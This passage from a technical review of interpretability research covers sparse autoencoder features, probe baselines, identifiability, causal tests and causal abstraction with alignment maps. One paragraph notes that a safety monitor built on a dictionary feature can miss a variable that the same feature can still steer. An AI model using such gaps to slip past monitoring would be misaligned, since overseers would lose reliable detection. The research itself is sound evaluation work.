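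Two different lists may still lead to the same decision, since SHIFT could remove gender from either if it appears in both. A more serious problem is that the training objective favours features at the wrong level of detail. In the cow example, a cow next to a boat gives the representation (0.5, 0.866), which has length 1. Rebuilding it from the cow and boat features takes two activations of 1 and incurs an L1 penalty of 2λ. A fourth feature that points along (0.5, 0.866) needs only one activation of 1, with a penalty of λ. If such photographs are common and the dictionary has room, training will add this "cow with boat" feature, and the cow feature will then not activate for cows near boats. This is called *feature absorption*: a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. Someone using SHIFT might then switch off a feature for women but leave on a separate one for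 female nurses.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) cites evidence that a second autoencoder can reconstruct one dictionary's features from a smaller set of features. A feature in the first dictionary may therefore be a combination of others.

The autoencoder's settings also matter. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on artificial languages with known rules (matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences). They replaced the model's representation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and counted how often the model still produced valid text. For the arithmetic language, TopK autoencoders scored 99.9% without normalisation and 0% when both inputs and reconstructions were normalised, while the best L1 setting reached 33%. No setting was best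 in every case. Some features had clear meanings, such as one that responds only to adjectives, but clamping these features to other values had no visible effect on the model's output.

A feature's fit to its description can therefore be weak evidence of its role. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that when activations occupy only part of the space, the same observations are compatible with any effect of an intervention that moves them outside that part. For example, if two activations h1 and h2 are always equal and the output equals h1, the formula 101·h1 − 100·h2 fits the same data, but under it raising h1 alone would have 101 times the effect. Fifty examples span at most 49 dimensions, so a score computed from fifty activations and outputs always leaves this ambiguity. Someone with access to the network can measure the effect by changing the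 activation and running the later layers.

### Comparisons with plain probes

An imperfect dictionary could still be the best available basis for prediction. The main test compares a classifier that uses a few dictionary features with an ordinary linear probe on the original representation.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes trained on dictionary features with probes trained on the original representation in conditions where dictionaries should have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Averaged over many datasets, logistic regression on the original representation performed better in every condition. The dictionary probes were better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of ordinary methods gave no consistent gain. Dictionaries at first seemed good at exposing spurious correlations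 and poor-quality data, but simple alternatives did about as well. In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wrote that early gains repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, and tested on requests unlike those in the training data. The dictionary features did worse than linear probes, which also take much less compute. Selecting meaningful features should help most under these conditions, because it leaves out what is peculiar to the training data. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

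Random dictionaries are an even harder baseline to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes parts of the autoencoder at random values and finds that single features still predict chosen concepts well. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match any given concept by chance. *SAE-Audit* (2026) predicts whether a clinical trial will be completed from its admission criteria. A probe on the trained dictionary's features was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than one on neurons, but only 1.8 points more accurate than one on a random dictionary (interval −1.2 to 4.9). The trained dictionary had a clearer advantage in naming, since descriptions of its features passed verification more often than those of random features.

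The results of SHIFT are consistent with dictionary features improving naming but not prediction. A probe needs labels for what it detects, and in the biographies an ordinary probe for profession learned gender because the labels did not separate the two. The dictionary provided a list of features that a person could read. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* makes the same distinction. It holds that the fair comparison for a known target is a supervised probe with the same information, but that a reusable vocabulary of features can still help people discover what they did not think to look for. The negative results therefore count heavily against using dictionary features as inputs to a predictor, but less against using them to find an unsuspected shortcut.

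### Making dictionaries reproducible

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, address the problem that sparse autoencoders can learn different features in different runs. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if two runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the features. This is weaker than recovering the true variables, since two runs could agree on the wrong features, but if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

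They first prove that a stable dictionary is not enough to determine which features are active. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. In the cow example, if activations may be negative, the vector (0.5, 0.866) can be either one cow plus one boat or minus one piano.

Their positive theorem excludes such cases by requiring

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

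for every z that uses only the features active in some pair of observed inputs. In words, features that occur in the data must not nearly cancel one another. The cow, boat and piano directions violate this, since z = (1, 1, 1) gives Dz = 0. The theorem also requires varied combinations of features, for instance that no two always appear together. Two runs then agree up to an error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

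Guided by this, Nelson and colleagues allowed negative activations in the TopK autoencoder, so that the dictionary does not need separate features for opposite directions. They also added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the condition above and replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one. The table shows the overlap between the sets of active features in two runs, where 1 means identical sets. Each input has 40 active features, so an overlap of 0.40 means that the runs share about 23 of them.

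| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M (text) | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative activations | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Negative activations and penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| All three changes | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On synthetic data that are sparse sums of dictionary directions, the full version is almost perfectly reproducible. On real networks it is the least reproducible of the four, even though it has the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training it. Another possibility is that real representations are not exact sparse sums, in which case the error cannot be made as small as the theorem requires.

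Greater stability also did not improve selection. On a benchmark that removes a spurious correlation from a probe by setting features to zero, the standard version scored 0.38 and the three modified versions scored between 0.29 and 0.35. Nelson and colleagues point out that this test may favour the standard version, because there zero clearly means a feature is absent.

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) also reports mixed results from adding a penalty that favours features whose values at one step determine their values at the next. The penalty made the overall pattern of change more reproducible between halves of the data, but made the individual features less reproducible.

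### Making features orthogonal

Miller and colleagues address the overlap between features instead of the variation between runs. If an intervention raises feature j by δ, the reading along feature k changes by δ times the dot product of their directions. For the cow and the boat, the reading changes by −½ for every unit of δ. They model a language model's output as depending on these readings and prove an upper bound on how far the output after an intervention differs from the output of a perfectly isolated one. Part of the bound is proportional to δ²(d − 1)μ, where d is the number of features and μ is the average squared dot product between two directions. Making the directions closer to orthogonal lowers μ and therefore tightens the bound.

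Features cannot all be orthogonal if there are more of them than coordinates. A classical inequality that the paper cites implies that (d − 1)μ is at least (d − m)/m, where d is the number of features and m is the number of coordinates. For the three directions in two coordinates, this minimum is ½, and they attain it. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma 2 2B, it is about 27. Two typical features can overlap by only about 0.02, but these overlaps add up over very many pairs. Sparsity helps because only a few features are active at a time.

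Miller and colleagues trained an existing autoencoder further with a penalty on these overlaps. They froze its decoder, inserted the autoencoder in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, and adapted the rest of the model to it. The model solved school mathematics problems about as well with the strictest penalty as without one. They then swapped features representing male first names in 3,960 cases built from 30 problems. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without it.

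Other measures of unwanted change varied less regularly with the penalty. The text stayed slightly closer to the original with the strictest penalty than with none, but strayed further with the two milder ones. A person's name does not affect the arithmetic, as the researchers note, so the test cannot show whether changing a feature that matters for the answer would have the right consequences. Because they adapted the language model to the dictionary, the cleaner features belong to the altered model, and anyone who wants to select features from a network already in use would have to alter that network first.

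## Testing whether a selected feature is causal

Researchers have four main ways to test a selected feature. In order of increasingly strong evidence, they can measure how well it correlates with a concept, switch it off inside the network, set it to a chosen value, or change the thing it represents in the world. Switching a feature off or setting its value shows only whether it drives the model's output. To show that it represents a cause of the outcome, researchers need to change the thing itself.

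### A feature for the hospital's scanner

Suppose a hospital and a clinic have one scanner each, and a network learns to diagnose pneumonia from equal numbers of their chest scans. The hospital takes sicker patients, so 60% of the people it scans have pneumonia, compared with 10% at the clinic. One feature in the network is 1 on scans from the hospital's machine and 0 on scans from the clinic's. In the extreme case, the diagnosis depends only on this feature, so the network predicts a 60% risk for every hospital scan and a 10% risk for every clinic scan.

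| Test | What a researcher does | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Compares the feature with labels on ordinary scans | It matches the scanner every time and has a correlation of 0.52 with pneumonia | What the feature may stand for |
| Switching off | Sets the feature to 0 on hospital scans | The predicted risk falls from 60% to 10% | Whether it drives the output |
| Setting a value | Sets the feature to 1 on clinic scans | The predicted risk rises from 10% to 60% | Whether it drives the output |
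| Changing the world | Sends each patient, from either site, to a scanner chosen at random | 35% of the patients have pneumonia, whichever machine they get | Whether the scanner causes pneumonia |

The feature passes both internal tests as clearly as possible, but the scanner does not cause pneumonia. If the clinic bought the hospital's type of scanner, the network would predict a 60% risk of pneumonia for patients whose real risk is 10%.

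A feature can also represent a cause even if it fails the internal tests. For example, an inhaled object that blocks an airway can lead to pneumonia, so a feature for such objects represents a cause of pneumonia even if the readout gives it no weight.

In a diagnosis, though, most of the useful features represent effects of the disease. Pneumonia causes a shadow on the lung, but painting over the shadow in the image does not cure the patient, so the shadow fails the test in the last row of the table, just as the scanner does. The two features respond differently when the disease changes. If antibiotics clear the infection, the shadow disappears from the next scan, while the scanner feature stays the same if the patient uses the same machine.

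Intervening in the real world can also correct the feature's name. If all the hospital's patients lie down for their scans and all the clinic's patients stand, the labels fit "scanner" and "lying down" equally well. Scanning a few standing patients on the hospital's machine would show which name is right.

### Features that correlate with one concept and move several

Correlation is a poor guide even for the narrower purpose of finding what drives the output. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues tested this using a grammar that generated 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence had a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also choose how strongly two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated.

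Mueller and colleagues ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the models' representations. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the concept labels. The probes had a much higher mean correlation coefficient than the autoencoders, so they recommend a supervised method to anyone who knows which concepts to look for.

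Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the correlation between concepts in the training data passed about 0.5. The exception was an autoencoder called SSAE, which learns from the differences between pairs of texts and kept its score until the two concepts always occurred together. For comparison, a background that agrees with the label in 95% of images has a correlation of 0.9 with it if the two classes are equally common.

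The dictionary features scored well on disentanglement. A typical feature responded to only one concept, although a concept needed at least ten features to represent it well. Based on these scores, one would expect changing a feature to affect only one concept.

Mueller and colleagues then changed the features. For each concept value, they chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on the output rather than the one that correlated best with the value, because other researchers had found that features that detect a concept often differ from those that control it. They set the feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, ran the rest of the model, and used probes on the last layer to measure how much each concept had changed. *Selectivity* is the change in the intended concept value divided by the sum of the changes in the values of the other concepts. The table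 gives the mean, with the value for the best feature in brackets.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) |
| L1 | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.06) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.32 (1.01) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.25 (0.98) |

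A selectivity of 0.25 means that the other concepts together moved four times as far as the intended one. But steering towards "news" can disturb seven other values (two voices, two tenses and three sentiments), so each would move a little over half as far as "news" on average, which is still a lot of interference. It was about as bad when the concepts were almost unrelated in the training data, so cleaner training data would not remove it. Part of it may come from steering at five times the highest natural activation, which takes the network well outside its usual range.

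### Why separate directions can have shared effects

Changing two features at once moved each concept by almost exactly the sum of the changes from each feature alone (R² between 0.93 and 1.00 for predicted versus actual changes). *From Isolation to Entanglement* interprets this as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces, meaning that neither alters the other's effect.

A small calculation shows how this is compatible with so much interference. Suppose that one feature changes only the coordinate x1 and another changes only x2, so their directions are at right angles. Let the later layers compute

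sentiment = 2·x1 + x2

science = 1.5·x1 + 3·x2.

Raising x1 by 1 raises sentiment by 2 and science by 1.5. Raising x2 by 1 raises sentiment by 1 and science by 3. Raising both by 1 gives the sums, 3 and 4.5, because the formulas contain no product of x1 and x2. Each feature still changes both concepts because the later layers use both coordinates to compute each concept. Making dictionary directions orthogonal, as Miller and colleagues tried to do, therefore cannot guarantee separate effects on the output.

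Additive effects are useful in practice because a user who knows the side effects can cancel them. Here, raising x1 by 1 and lowering x2 by 0.5 raises sentiment by 1.5 and leaves science unchanged. This is easy with four concepts, but in a real model nobody has a full list of the concepts that a change might disturb. The study covers only four categorical concepts, in sentences generated from a grammar.

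### Features that never activate

A dictionary feature can match a variable almost perfectly yet never respond to it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows this in a toy network that compresses 32 known variables into eight coordinates. The network represents 22 of them well and drops the rest. Bal trained two 128-feature TopK autoencoders. The one that kept four features active per input worked well, and the one that kept 13 worked badly.

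A variable usually counts as recovered if some dictionary direction has a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. Bal used inputs that contained only that variable, switched off the matching feature, and measured the change in the output. If the feature had not activated on any of 500 such inputs, switching it off had no effect, and Bal classed it as *causally inert*.

According to the paper's summary, up to 77% of recovered features were inert, but that figure is 17 of the 22 matched pairs in the bad autoencoder, whether or not they reached the 0.90 threshold for recovery. Only about 11% of the variables reached it at that setting, so most of the 17 had never counted as recovered. Bal identifies one that had, with a cosine of 0.92. In a second run with stricter control over the computation, 3 of 18 recovered features (17%) were inert in the bad autoencoder and 2 of 22 (9%) in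 the good one. The number of variables recovered in the bad autoencoder at the same setting rose from two or three in the first run to 18 in the second, so such counts can vary widely between training runs.

The two inert matches in the good autoencoder were nearly exact, with cosines above 0.999. The toy network had stored two variables as opposite directions along one axis, like (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The autoencoder learned one feature for the axis, and because its encoder lets only positive values through, the feature activated for one variable and never for the other. A scoring rule that ignores the sign of the cosine matches the feature to both variables. Keeping the sign would have prevented this, so the scoring is part of the problem.

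The two internal tests disagreed completely on these features. Switching one such feature off had no effect on the second variable, but setting it to a negative value raised that variable 310 times as much as it changed the other variables on average. A safety monitor based on the feature would therefore miss the variable, though someone steering the network could use the feature to control it. Bal found five such pairs across the two autoencoders and recommends testing a feature the way it will be used.

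The evidence from a real model is limited. Bal checked a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small against 83 concepts, lowering the cosine threshold to 0.5 because the concept directions were themselves estimates. Only seven concepts passed, and the feature matched to one of them never activated. Seven features are too few to estimate how often this happens. One dictionary direction was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Checking whether a feature activates takes very little compute, since it only requires running the encoder on examples that contain the concept.

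### Matching a network to an algorithm

Switching features on and off one at a time tests their individual effects. *Causal abstraction* is a more demanding standard, under which a network counts as carrying out an algorithm if it responds to interventions as the algorithm would. Geiger and colleagues set out the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) with a task from animal psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output "yes" if both pairs show the same relation, meaning that both match or both are mismatched.

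One candidate algorithm computes L, whether the first two objects match, and R, whether the last two match, and answers "yes" if L and R are equal. The test uses *interchange interventions*:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as A A B C. Here L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, such as D E F F, where L is false.
3. Take the part of the representation that supposedly holds L, replace its value in the base run with its value from the source run, and let the later layers finish.
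4. Compare the result with the algorithm's. With L and R both false, the algorithm answers "yes", so the network should too.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs on which the network's output after the intervention matches the causal model's prediction. The inserted feature value comes from a real input, so this test avoids the extreme values that steering often uses.

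The hard part is finding what holds L, which is rarely a set of single coordinates. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts the representation into new coordinates, some of which stand for L. They swap those coordinates and then undo the map. Distributed alignment search trains the map to maximize the accuracy, usually allowing only rotations. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to find the algorithm in a network trained on the matching task, but groups of unrotated neurons were not.

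### Maps flexible enough to match anything

Because training chooses the map, a high accuracy may reflect the map more than the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
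- No two inputs produce the same representation in any layer.
- Every output is reachable from every layer.
- The network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

The proof uses the map like a lookup table. Every input has its own representation, so the map can identify the input exactly. The map can also send the result of each swap to a representation that makes the network output the answer the algorithm requires, because every output is reachable.

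Experiments showed that training can find such maps, even in networks that cannot do the task. On the matching task, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy with a network whose weights were still random. Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Only the two larger models had learned this task, yet a flexible map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. In such cases, the map itself must be performing the computation attributed to the network.

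In practice, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map for one algorithm, which simply copies the first object, probably because the flexible map was still too small. With maps restricted to rotations, accuracy followed the language model's own performance during training much more closely than with flexible maps. The restriction therefore looks sensible, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify it formally, and there is evidence that networks store some variables nonlinearly. Their dilemma is that researchers may miss real variables if they restrict the map, but will find whatever they propose if they don't.

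### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can combine a direction that only detects something with a direction that controls something else.

Suppose a language model's representation contains two variables, g and n. The variable g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" if n is negative, and it never uses g to choose the verb. All the sentences have singular subjects, so n = −1. Now define the features u = g and v = n − g. This map is linear and invertible, with n = u + v. A sentence about a man has u = −1 and v = 0. If we keep v fixed and replace u with 1, its value in a sentence about a woman, then n becomes 1 and the model writes "are". We would conclude from this test that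 gender controls the verb through u, although the link between them comes only from the map.

This happened in the language model Pythia-1B, where Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the absurd rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. A rotation combined with a small linear step had a strong effect on sentences outside the training set, and rotations alone had a weaker effect.

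One benchmark listed the carry in addition as a plausible variable. In 27 + 64, for example, the units sum to 11, so a one carries over to the tens. Researchers found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to hold this carry. Swapping in its value from a sum without a carry changed the answer from 91 to 81, as expected if the feature held the carry. But the inputs differed along one direction, while the answers changed along another, perpendicular direction. Deleting both directions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model hardly needed the feature to add, even though the feature could control the answer. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

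In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion", in which an intervention works by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally dormant. Other researchers replied that a real variable may well lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions does not make a finding false. Sutter and colleagues accept that the direction which detects something may be a real feature that the model uses elsewhere, but they object to joining two directions that the model's own computation does not connect.

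### What the replies concede

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem. They think a network does implement any algorithm that some map matches to it, because the map gives real control over the network's answers, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. People usually want to predict what a system will do with inputs they have not tried, and seldom want to explain a fixed list of answers. A child who really compares relations between pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare relations between pairs of arrows. An algorithm found through a contrived map gives no reason to expect similar success on new inputs.

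The objectors' own results support this reply. Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed on names that were not used in training. Geiger and colleagues also cite some positive evidence from research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in another currency.

Testing on new inputs is a necessary check on any alignment map, but not a sufficient one. The parasite features passed on sentences outside the training set because both of the directions they combined were general features of the model. A researcher also has to delete the supposed variable and see whether the model's ordinary performance suffers, because a search for high interchange accuracy does not test this.

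Even a perfect alignment map would show only that the diagnosis network computes and uses "which scanner", not that scanners cause pneumonia.

### Learning features from changes in the answer

The methods so far test a concept that someone has already named or a feature from an existing dictionary. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, instead learn features by asking what has to change for a model to give a different answer. Their example is a language model that reads a short biography and says whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It says yes for lawyers and no for painters. For jobs in between, such as accountant, it says yes more often for men. The answers fall into four groups:

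- high-income occupations
- middle-income occupations, men
- middle-income occupations, women
- low-income occupations.

Moving between the two middle groups requires changing only gender. Gender is therefore a *causal differentiating concept*, meaning that changing it is necessary and sometimes sufficient to move from one group of answers to another. The method assumes that every concept that affects the answers differentiates at least one pair of groups in this way. It also assumes that the log-probability of each group depends linearly on the concepts.

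A small layer on top of the language model learns a few numbers that predict the group of answers. This alone recovers the concepts only up to a linear mixture, so training also uses a second loss term to find, for each pair of groups, two examples whose representations differ in just one of these numbers. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the two loss terms together recover the concepts up to order and scale, so each number corresponds to one concept.

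One test used real biographies with simulated answers, so that the true concepts were known. With Llama 3.1 8B, the new method had a disentanglement score of 0.86, but only 0.05 without its second term. The two sparse autoencoder features that best predicted the answers scored at most 0.49, and even choosing the best feature for each true concept gave only 0.76. The comparison favours the new method because the autoencoders were not trained to predict these answers.

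They also applied the method to Llama's real refusals of harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding requests. It found two coordinates, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. There is no list of true concepts to check this against, and they acknowledge that the assumption about single changes is difficult to verify.

The evidence that these features are causal is mostly correlational. The scores measure how well each coordinate matches a known concept, and Goyal and colleagues leave steering with the learned features to future work. If the method worked as intended on the diagnosis network, it would select the scanner, because the network gives a different diagnosis only if the scanner changes.
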